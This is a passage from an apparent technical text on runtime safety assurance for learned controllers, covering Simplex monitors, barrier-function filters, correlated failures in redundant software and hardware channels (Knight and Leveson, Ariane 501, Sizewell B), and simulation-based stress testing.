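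When the delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, its stored plan might be to brake at 5 metres per second squared for twenty cycles and then hold the brake. Because the commands are fixed in advance, the prediction has to include every disturbance that could occur during the stop. If the true deceleration can be anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5 metres per second squared, the vehicle stops after 9.1 to 11.1 metres, and the monitor has to check that entire range.

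A monitor that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but it would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which gives conditions under which the learned controller stays in control throughout. Every command the controller proposes must leave the machine recoverable, the backup must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every safe plan.

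A simulation tested the design on 15 F-16s crossing a circle at the same time. The neural networks flying the aircraft caused a collision without the monitor, but with it all the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart and ended up circling as if at a roundabout.

The prediction needs an accurate model of the machine, so the run-time check is no better protected than the ellipsoid against a fault that changes the machine's physics. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider the need for a model too burdensome, because conventional control theory needs one as well, which is a fair comparison between methods.

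### Filters that change the command

A safety filter modifies the learned controller's command instead of replacing the controller. The usual kind uses a control barrier function, h(x), which is zero or positive inside the recoverable set and negative outside it. The filter lets h fall, but only at a limited rate:

ḣ ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall approaches zero too, so h never becomes negative. In each cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find which of the commands that satisfy this rule is closest to the proposed one.

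For the delivery vehicle, h = 10d − v² describes the recoverable set. If b is the braking deceleration, h changes at a rate of −10v + 2vb, so the rule becomes

b ≥ 5 − γ(10d − v²)/(2v)

At 10 metres per second, the filter requires at least this much braking:

| Distance to the van | Least braking with γ = 1 | Least braking with γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m | 2.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 12 m | 4 m/s² | 0 |
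| 11 m | 4.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

With γ = 1, the filter intervenes early and gently. If the policy commands braking of 1 at 15 metres, the filter raises it to 2.5, but it would leave a command of 3 unchanged. With γ = 5, the filter does nothing until the last two metres.

Hobbs and colleagues state two conditions for such a filter. Obeying the rule must keep the state inside the set, and every state in the set must have an available command that obeys the rule. The vehicle meets the second condition because full braking always satisfies the inequality. If h were d instead, the rule wouldn't contain b, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. For complicated machines, finding a valid h is so difficult that some researchers train a neural network to represent it.

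*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, by Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), describes software that builds these filters from a model and a list of safety limits. It calculates the derivatives automatically, which prevents mistakes in the algebra but not in the model.

Researchers disagree about how smoothly filters work. Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters partly because switching between controllers can make commands jump back and forth. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) object that filters also make commands jump near the edge of the safe set, where small fluctuations in the state turn the constraint on and off. They add that the filter's optimisation may have no solution or may not finish in time. Hobbs and colleagues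 recommend a separate backup controller in case the filter finds no solution.

### What each proof requires

| | Classic Simplex | Black-Box Simplex | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The linear equations hold throughout the ellipsoid | The prediction is accurate for the whole backup plan | The equations of motion hold throughout the recoverable set |
| Disturbances | Too weak to push x′Px past 1 | Within the range that the prediction covers | Within a bound that the rule includes |
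| State estimate | Error smaller than the margin at the switch | The prediction starts from the true state, or from a range that contains it | Error smaller than a margin added to h |
| Timing | The monitor and backup run in every cycle | The stored plan reaches the actuators on time | The optimisation finishes, or another backup takes over |

The basic versions of classic Simplex and the barrier filter assume there are no disturbances, although a design can often tolerate small ones. In the two-number example, the backup can keep the state inside the ellipsoid under any unexpected acceleration up to about 0.37, but an acceleration of 0.5 could force it out.

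### A valid proof with a false premise

Suppose the delivery vehicle's brake triggers 12 metres from an obstacle when the speed is 10 metres per second. Decelerating at 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, and the other 2 metres cover a delay of up to 0.2 seconds. This proves that the vehicle always stops in time.

Now a fault halves the braking force. The vehicle needs 10²/(2 × 2.5) = 20 metres but has only 12. Even if the brake acts without delay, the vehicle hits the obstacle at

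√(10² − 2 × 2.5 × 12) = √40 ≈ 6.3 metres per second

The proof is still valid, because it shows that the vehicle stops if it can brake at 5. The fault makes that premise false.

The more sophisticated methods fail in the same way. A Black-Box monitor would predict a 10-metre stop and approve the plan. The barrier filter with γ = 1 starts braking 20 metres from the obstacle, where full braking would have stopped even the damaged vehicle just in time. But it commands only a little braking at first, and the vehicle produces half of that. By the time the filter commands full braking, the vehicle can no longer stop in the remaining distance, and it hits the obstacle at about 5.6 metres per second.

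### Allowing for larger disturbances

The most direct response is to assume weaker brakes. If the proof has to hold for braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, the trigger distance grows from 12 metres to 22, including the allowance for delay. If the policy normally starts to steer around a parked van from 15 metres away, the fallback layer does not intervene with a 12-metre trigger, but with a 22-metre trigger it brakes for every parked van. The operator could instead keep the 12-metre trigger and limit the speed to about 7.3 metres per second, but this makes every trip slower to allow for a fault that most vehicles will never have. Neither option helps if the brake fails completely.

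### Designs for damaged machines and crashed computers

Other designs try to detect the fault or compensate for it. RSimplex detects it with a second monitor that checks for drift from the model. L1Simplex, an earlier design by the same researchers, uses an adaptive controller as the backup. This controller repeatedly compares the machine's motion with a prediction, treats the difference as the effect of damage or disturbances, and adjusts its commands to cancel it. A filter removes rapid changes from the correction so that fast adaptation doesn't make the machine shake.

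If half the braking force is missing, an adaptive backup can command twice as much, but only while the brake has force in reserve. In an emergency stop the brake is already fully on, so the fault shrinks the recoverable set and only braking earlier can help. A drift monitor could trigger earlier braking if it detected the weak brake during an ordinary stop, but it gets no information about the brake while the vehicle is cruising. Like RSimplex, L1Simplex needs a bound on the damage in advance and doesn't cover failed sensors or actuators.

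Computer faults need a different solution. Classic Simplex protects the machine from errors in the learned controller, but an operating system crash can also disable the monitor and the backup. Abdi and colleagues deal with this by restarting the whole computer from read-only memory, which many embedded systems can do very quickly. In each cycle, the backup runs first and places a safe command in the actuator's buffer. The learned controller then computes its own command, which the monitor checks before letting it replace the safe one. If the backup doesn't finish on time, a hardware timer stops receiving its regular signal and forces a restart.

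The proof then depends on scheduling, because the interrupted tasks have to run again before their deadlines. Abdi and colleagues give an example of three tasks that normally all finish on time. A restart just before time 10 makes the slowest task miss its deadline at time 22, even if the restart takes no time.

Their assumptions are unusually explicit. The method assumes that faults can stop the backup from producing a command but can't make it produce a wrong one, can't alter sensor readings, and can't recur before the critical tasks have completed a full cycle. It therefore covers a crashed operating system, but not a weak brake, a dirty lidar window or a speed reported in the wrong units.

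### Recoverable sets for current conditions

A single recoverable set has to allow for the worst conditions anywhere. Jäger and colleagues avoid this by building a set for the conditions the machine currently faces. Their example is a parcel-delivery robot that has to stay within one metre of a planned path. How easily it can return to the path depends on how sharply the path bends.

Before the robot drives, the method divides the path's possible curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, software tests small regions of starting states and keeps those from which the backup provably returns to the path without exceeding the one-metre limit. This took about 100 minutes per backup configuration on a laptop. On the road, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and treats a state as safe only if it passed the test for every range that might apply. This check took 0.03 milliseconds on average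 and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control cycle.

In 4,000 simulated tests of the design, with the main controller's steering commands reversed, the robot stayed within 0.98 metres of the path. The simulations used the same equations as the proof. The monitor only had to look one cycle ahead, as the theory predicted.

Jäger and colleagues then added wheel slip and sensor noise in a more realistic simulator, and the same rule let the robot stray between 1.8 and 3.3 metres. On the real robot, the largest deviations were between 5 and 11 metres. They then made the monitor look further ahead so that it intervened sooner. A horizon of ten cycles prevented violations with either of two backups alone, but there were three violations when the robot could switch between them. Only the longest horizon they tried, 15 cycles (0.75 seconds), kept every configuration within the limit.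 In a final test with a 12-cycle horizon, a neural network trained on human driving stayed within 0.42 metres of an urban path in all three runs.

This shows how much can depend on a model's assumptions. The proof was correct for its equations, but they leave out wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits. The longer horizon compensated for these effects on one robot, but the engineers found it by trial and error, and no proof covers it.

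The delivery vehicle could apply the same idea to wet roads, assuming a deceleration of 4 in the rain and 5 in dry weather to avoid braking too early on dry days. But this works only for conditions that the designers included and the vehicle can recognise. The robot has trouble recognising even curvature, because smoothing out the noise in its estimate can hide a sharp bend. A vehicle that doesn't measure the state of its brakes can't select the right set for worn brakes.

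### When the safety case survives a new learned controller

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, by Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), examines when a controller can be retrained without a new safety proof if the monitor can't observe the full state. The paper is a draft with proofs but no experiments.

One kind of monitor works as a gate. It estimates a range of states the machine could be in, computes a set of commands that are safe in all of them, and engages the backup if the learned controller proposes anything else. A command is safe if the backup can still recover afterwards. The gate fails if its set contains any unsafe command, whether or not the learned controller chooses it.

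The main theorem is that this failure probability equals the chance that the worst possible learned controller gets an unsafe command through the gate. The chance can't be higher, because the controller can act only through the gate, or lower, because some controller would pick an unsafe command whenever the set contained one. A bound on the gate's failure probability is therefore necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that holds for every learned controller.

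Over a whole mission, the probability of breaking a safety limit is at most

Γ + Σεₜ + η

Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the estimated range. The term εₜ is the probability that, at step t, the gate admits a command that is unsafe for some state inside the range. It is zero if the gate uses a fixed, correct calculation without sampling. The last term, η, is the remaining risk in the design-time proof of the backup. The learned controller doesn't appear in the bound, so replacing it can change how often the backup takes over but not the guarantee.

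Each term has to hold for every possible learned controller, so it cannot be an average over one controller's behaviour. In the earlier example of a brake that fails more often on bends, the old policy's average failure rate no longer held after retraining. The failure rate on bends alone, 1 in 100, would still hold, because it covers even a policy that hands over only on bends.

Wan and colleagues identify several designs for which the guarantee fails:

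- **Testing one command at a time:** suppose the gate wrongly accepts each unsafe command with a probability of 5%, and the learned controller can try again after a rejection. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe command gets through rises to 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. A new controller that retries more often is more dangerous, even though the gate is unchanged.
- **Trusting the controller's confidence:** if the gate skips its check when the learned controller reports high confidence, an overconfident controller can bypass it.
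- **A second route to the actuators:** the gate can't stop commands that never pass through it.
- **An estimate tuned to one controller:** a range of states calibrated on one controller's runs may be wrong for the states that its successor reaches.

The estimated range also has to be correct for all quantities at once. If a state has 13 quantities, each with its own 95% interval and independent errors, all 13 intervals contain their true values only 51% of the time.

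A second theorem limits what any gate can do when two states look alike. Suppose that holding speed is safe on an empty road but not when a dirty lidar window hides a van. Let α be the probability that the gate fails when the van is there, and β the probability that it refuses to let the vehicle hold speed on the empty road. Let δ measure how different the monitor's observations are in the two cases, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if it can always tell them apart. Then

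α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the observations are identical with and without the van, a gate that wrongly holds speed at most 1% of the time when the van is there must refuse to hold speed on at least 99% of empty roads. If δ is 0.9, it must still refuse on at least 9% of them. This limit comes from the observations, so a better algorithm can't avoid it.

Wan and colleagues list three ways to operate safely despite this. Designers can rule out the dangerous state in advance, for example with a washer that reliably keeps the window clean. The gate can allow only commands that are safe in both states, or it can hand over to the backup. Under either of the last two options, the delivery vehicle would hardly ever drive, because only stopping is safe if a hidden van may always be ahead. A second sensor that dirt affects differently would increase δ, as long as the same fault doesn't disable both. But if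 the designers don't anticipate the dirty window, the gate's estimated range may leave out the hidden van, and the true Γ is higher than the one in the safety case.

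## When the main system and its backup fail together

The value of a backup, such as a second sensor, depends on how often it fails at the same time as the system it protects.

A nuclear reactor may have two shutdown systems, or channels, either of which can stop it. An occasion when the reactor has to shut down is called a demand. The probability that both channels fail on the same demand is the product of their individual failure rates only if the failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one channel makes a failure of the other no more likely. In that case, two channels that each fail on one demand in 1,000 would both fail on one demand in a million.

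Suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from causes that disable both, such as the failure of a shared power supply. These causes produce a joint failure on 0.05 × 0.001 of demands, or 50 in a million. If the remaining failures are independent, they add (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 1 in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, roughly fifty times the original answer. Even if engineers eliminated every failure that affects only one channel, the joint rate would fall only to 50 in a million.

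### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. Engineers once hoped that such programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 programs written separately by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

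Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 127 inputs on which two or more failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

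Some pairs of programs were far from independent. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Some programmers had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others had forgotten that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

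Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 7 in 10,000 for a single program and 4 in 100,000 for a group of three, a roughly 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

### The dispute over the experiment

The reply responds to criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students. They objected that the experiment used a small problem, casual development methods and too little testing. In their own study, six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

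Knight and Leveson respond that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two programs can fail on the same input through different faults. In their experiment, many of the faults behind coincident failures were in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. They also point out that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. They add that a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used a development method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence.

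Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on independence, because they tested it and the studies cited against them apparently did not. The objection about scale is harder to dismiss, because students wrote every program and the longest had about 1,000 lines. The experiment therefore can't show how strongly failures would coincide in a large industrial system. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested and did not claim that N-version programming was useless.

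The question is relevant again because language models have made extra versions cheap to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. Versions written by one model, or by several models trained on similar code, may well share mistakes, as the students' programs did.

### Why separate work does not produce independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain coincident failures without assuming any contact between the teams. Let θ be the difficulty of a particular demand, defined as the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. If two teams work separately, the probability that both their programs fail on that demand is θ × θ. The probability of a joint failure on a random demand is therefore the average of θ² over all demands. By the definition of variance,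 this is

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average of θ, and so the average failure rate of a single program. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if all demands are equally difficult. In this model, the simple product p² is therefore the best possible case.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, equally common condition, 60%. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because one coin landing tails makes it slightly more likely that the condition favours tails.

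The effect is much larger when failures are concentrated on a few hard demands. In each row below, a channel fails on one demand in 1,000 overall:

| Share of demands that are hard | Failure rate on hard demands | Both channels fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

In the third row, p² is 0.000001 and the variance is 0.000099, so nearly all of the joint failure rate comes from the variation in difficulty. The main channel fails only on hard demands, and when it does, the other channel has a 10% chance of failing too. Testing each channel separately on random demands would give the same failure rate in all four rows.

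Adding channels reduces failures less than it would if the channels failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but it takes 17 programs when inputs vary in difficulty as much as the example assumes. On inputs where most programs would fail, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

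### An identical backup on Ariane 501

The bottom row of the table describes two identical copies of a program that receive the same inputs. The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up less than a minute after lift-off in June 1996. Its two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement, had identical hardware and software, with one active and the other on standby.

The official inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to software that tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was too large, and the active unit shut down. The standby unit had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason, so the flight computer had no working unit to switch to. It then treated a diagnostic message from the active unit as flight data and swivelled the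 engine nozzles so far that aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal velocity more slowly, so the number had always stayed in range. The calculation wasn't needed after lift-off. The unmodelled fault on Ariane 5 was a simple one, a known quantity outside its assumed range. The designers had included the backup to protect against random hardware failures, not design errors. A fleet of vehicles running the same software has a similar weakness, because a single cause can stop them all at once.

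Identical copies sometimes protect against software errors. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of their software on loosely coupled machines. The second copy kept the system going through 82% of software failures, because many of these failures occurred only when a computer's memory and running tasks were in a particular state, and the two machines were rarely in the same state. By contrast, Ariane's two units received nearly the same motion data at nearly the same time.

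### Designs that find different demands hard

The Eckhardt and Lee model assumes that both channels come from the same pool of possible programs, so what is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two channels come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The slides of Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, give the resulting formula:

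P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the joint failure rate is lower than it would be if the channels failed independently.

Suppose 1% of demands are hard for each channel, and each channel fails on a tenth of its hard demands. If the hard demands are the same for both, the joint failure rate is 1 in 10,000, as before. If half of channel A's hard demands are also hard for channel B, the rate falls only to 1 in 20,000. To reach the one in a million that independence predicts, only one in a hundred of A's hard demands could also be hard for B. If none are hard for both, the channels never fail together.

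Engineers therefore need to choose designs with different weaknesses, which is harder than making the designs look different. Reactor designers, for example, have one channel respond to temperature and another to pressure or flow. On the delivery vehicle, a lidar complements a camera in the dark but much less in thick fog, which degrades both sensors.

Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software in several airliners, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because separating the teams would restrict the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements. Both companies used different processors in the redundant computers. By 2001, no catastrophic failure in service had been reported for such diverse software, but Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the data are too sparse to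 show how much the diversity contributed.

The covariance is hard to measure for very reliable systems because joint failures are rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability levels that life-critical software needs. Such experiments would need billions of failure-free trials, and the two channels would have to run together in each one, because testing them separately doesn't measure how often they fail together.

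### The backup's failure rate given a demand

In a reactor, a demand comes from the plant, and both shutdown channels face it. In a fallback layer, the demand often arises because the learned controller has steered the machine towards danger. The backup controller therefore faces a selection of situations that the learned controller found hard. The relevant calculation is

P(both fail) = P(learned controller fails) × P(backup fails, given that the learned controller has failed)

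Suppose it rains heavily for 2% of the delivery vehicle's driving time, and the emergency brake fails to prevent a collision in 5% of stops in heavy rain but never otherwise. Test stops spread evenly over all driving would give a failure rate of 0.1%. But suppose the camera also works badly in heavy rain, so that half of the occasions when the learned policy needs the brake occur in those conditions. The brake then fails on 2.5% of the occasions when it is needed, 25 times the rate in the tests.

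A simulation can miss the connection between main-system and backup failures even if it starts from real handover states. If engineers save only the vehicle's position and speed at each handover and then draw the road's grip at random, most of the simulated stops will be on dry roads. They also need to save the weather, road surface and sensor condition, or draw them from a distribution that depends on the handover state.

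Rushby applies the same reasoning to a monitor. A monitor that detects 99.9% of obstacles in ordinary driving may detect far fewer of those that the learned controller misses, because obstacles that are small, dark or half hidden can be hard for both to detect.

### A backup simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid estimating the overlap for one kind of system. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two shutdown channels. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might be free of design faults.

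Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". Perfect means that it would never fail in a safety-critical way, however long it operated. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the simple channel is perfect, the system can't fail.
2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails on every demand that defeats the complex channel.
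3. Whether the simple channel is perfect is a fixed fact about its design and doesn't depend on which demand occurs. Once p_A and p_B are known, this fact is therefore independent of whether the complex channel fails on a random demand.
4. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

If the complex channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the simple channel is imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. We can multiply the two figures because the 1%, p_B, is a probability of imperfection. Multiplying by the simple channel's failure rate instead would repeat the mistake of assuming that the two channels fail independently.

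The argument depends on the safety requirements that define "perfect" being the right ones, because a channel can satisfy its specification and still fail if the specification leaves out a hazard. It also depends on having very little machinery connecting the two channels, since a fault there could disable both. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures, which they regard as small and better understood, though the model can include them.

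Assessors don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. Suppose they think it equally likely that the project understood its requirements well or badly. In the good case, p_A is 0.0001 and p_B is 0.001, and in the bad case they are 0.0019 and 0.019. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is 1.8 in 100,000, nearly twice the product of the averages.

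Shared sensors are another weak point. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from measurements of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. This software had no backup of a different design. Apollo's backup guidance system took some of its data from the primary system.

Perfection is much harder to claim for the delivery vehicle's brake than for a hard-wired shutdown circuit. Engineers might reasonably be 99% sure that the brake's software has no faults, but if there is any wet road on which the vehicle can't stop in time, the fallback as a whole is imperfect. Then p_B is 1, and the bound is no better than the learned controller's own failure rate. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may have a small probability of failure, in *Modelling the probability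 of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. That probability still has to account for wet roads and worn brakes, so justifying it requires evidence about the physical machine as well as the code.

When two channels can each stop a machine, it also makes more unneeded stops. These are usually tolerable in a reactor but can be dangerous for a vehicle in traffic, so designers have a reason to let the backup use more information, including information from the learned system.

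### When the two systems share information

Perception Simplex pairs a vehicle's learned perception system with a simple lidar-based obstacle detector. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), this detector is certain to find any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. Engineers can use this rule to calculate a maximum speed at which the vehicle can always stop in time. If the learned system misses an obstacle that the simple detector finds, the vehicle brakes to a halt. The guarantee covers only static obstacles and assumes that the sensors and brakes work. The vehicle also brakes for objects in the next lane, because the simple detector has no information about lanes.

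Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer and the learned system exchange information. The safety layer sends the position of an obstacle that the learned system has missed, and the learned system can then propose a new route. The safety argument still holds because the safety layer checks the new command and brakes if it is still unsafe. With this link, the vehicle completed its route in 29 of 39 runs in a driving simulator.

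Making the safety layer depend on the learned system is riskier. The safety layer uses the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries to decide whether an obstacle is in the vehicle's path. It brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, eases off the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. In ten simulated runs past an obstacle near the lane, the vehicle completed its route seven times, compared with once under Perception Simplex. In ten runs with an undetected obstacle directly ahead, neither design had a collision, whereas the learned system alone crashed every time. Ten runs are too few to establish a low failure rate, even for that scenario.

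Bansal and colleagues justify the lane link by proving that it preserves the original guarantee when the only fault is in obstacle detection. The proof requires lane detection and obstacle detection to be independent, which they define as neither function depending on the other's output. They do not let the safety layer use any output that the learned obstacle detector depends on, because a single fault in that output could disable both detectors.

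This definition concerns the flow of information, and two functions that satisfy it can still fail together. In the experiments, one network, TransFuser++, produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. Low sun could hide both a grey van and the lane markings beside it. Two functions that exchange no information can still fail in the same difficult scenes, just as programs written separately by Knight and Leveson's students failed on the same inputs.

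Bansal and colleagues also calculate what happens when both functions are faulty. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault leads directly to an unsafe command, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The third column uses invented values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5:

| Design | Probability of an unsafe command | Example |
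|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 91% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | about 50% |

Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal and point out that neither design guarantees safety in this case. They also argue that a vehicle needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway, just as it needs working brakes. But a vehicle that misjudges its lane still brakes for a van ahead under Perception Simplex, whereas under Synergistic Simplex it may treat the van as being in the next lane and only ease off the throttle.

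How much this matters depends on how often the two faults coincide. Suppose each is present in one scene in 1,000. They coincide in one scene in a million if they are independent, but in one in 10,000 if they follow the third row of the earlier table. The experiments provide no evidence on how often the faults coincide, because faults were injected only into obstacle detection and the lane estimates were assumed to be correct.

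## Simulation studies and deliberate fault injection

Every simulation study leaves something out, as the Synergistic Simplex experiments left out lane faults. The omissions depend on how engineers choose the conditions for each run. They can draw the conditions at random from an error model, use a search algorithm to steer the simulation towards failure, or deliberately inject a fault and observe the response.

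| Design | What it can find | What number it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | Failures that are fairly common under the error model | An estimated failure probability, if the model is right |
| Guided search | Rare failures that the model allows | A count of failures found, which doesn't measure risk |
| Fault injection | How the fallback layer responds to a chosen fault | The share of runs that fail, given that fault |

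Suppose engineers simulate 200 emergency stops by the delivery vehicle with half its braking force missing, and 120 end in a collision. The fallback layer then fails in about 60% of demands with this fault, which is evidence about p_U, the failure probability when an unmodelled fault is present. Because the engineers put the fault into every run, the simulations provide no evidence about q, the share of demands in which such a fault occurs.

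### A rover and an artificial pancreas

Phan and colleagues used random simulation to test Neural Simplex, the design that retrains its neural network while the backup is in charge. In one case study, a disk-shaped rover with 32 distance sensors had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. Its backup controller brakes to a stop, turns to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives on. The rover's monitor, like the delivery vehicle's, checks a tenth of a second ahead. It switches to the backup if the rover could then no longer stop at least 20 centimetres from every obstacle, plus a margin of one centimetre for objects that stick out between two sensor beams. At the top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the backup takes over 41 centimetres from an obstacle. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away, which prevents rapid switching between the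 two.

The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting positions. It was in control for 70,974 time steps, and the software updated the network once in each step. Phan and colleagues then ran the network without its backup from 1,000 starting positions. The original network would have triggered a takeover in 100 of these runs and reached the target in 865. The retrained network would have triggered a takeover in 8 and reached the target in 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training only reduced the number of runs with a takeover from 100 to 78, probably because few of those steps took place near the switching boundary.

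The other main case study was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Insulin can't be removed once the patient has received it, so the backup can only turn off the pump. A state is recoverable if the patient's blood glucose would never fall below 4 millimoles per litre after the pump is turned off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Without the backup, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, and the retrained network in none. Phan and colleagues report only 61 updates to the network, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers that should each have produced at least one.

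Both case studies measure how often the network needs the fallback layer but provide almost no evidence on how well that layer works. The monitor predicts with the same equations that simulate the rover and the patient, and both controllers receive the full state, so the backup can hardly fail. The rover's sensors and brakes always work, and the obstacles stay in the same places during training and testing. Phan and colleagues note that a real pancreas controller may perform badly because the patient's body differs from the model used in training. This mismatch would also make the monitor's predictions wrong, but the simulations did not include it. Phan and colleagues planned to handle differences between the model and the real system by adding techniques from L1Simplex, the design with an adaptive backup.

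One study compared two ways of training a network to balance a pendulum on a cart. When the software replaced every unrecoverable command with the backup's command and trained the network on the replacement, the resulting network issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. When the software instead penalised the original command, the resulting network issued none. Training that hides the consequences of bad commands can therefore produce a controller that depends heavily on its backup.

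### Searching for rare failures

Random simulation is slow to find failures in a system that seldom fails, such as the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a fallback layer for human pilots. When two aircraft are about 20 to 40 seconds from a possible collision, ACAS X issues instructions to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. An aviation standards body accepted it in 2018 as the successor to TCAS, the system airliners already carried.

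While ACAS X was still in development, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched prototypes for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. One search goes like this:

1. The simulator draws starting positions, speeds and headings for the aircraft and keeps them for the whole search.
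2. At each one-second step, the search algorithm picks a seed, which is a number that fixes the output of the simulator's random-number generator. The seed determines what the pilots do next, such as turning or changing their climb rate.
3. The simulator moves the aircraft and reports how likely those actions were under its model of pilot behaviour.
4. The run ends with a near collision or at a time limit, and the algorithm calculates the total reward.
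5. The algorithm starts again. It returns more often to seeds that led to high rewards, but keeps trying new ones.
6. After 2,000 runs, it outputs the sequence of seeds with the highest reward, which engineers can replay.

Replaying the same seeds always returned the simulation to the same point, even though the prototype was a compiled program whose internal state the researchers couldn't read or set. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) adds that the simulator contains so many sensor, aircraft and pilot models that controlling each one separately would be impractical.

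If xₜ is the set of random disturbances at step t and sₜ the state, the total reward is

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R after a near collision

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d otherwise

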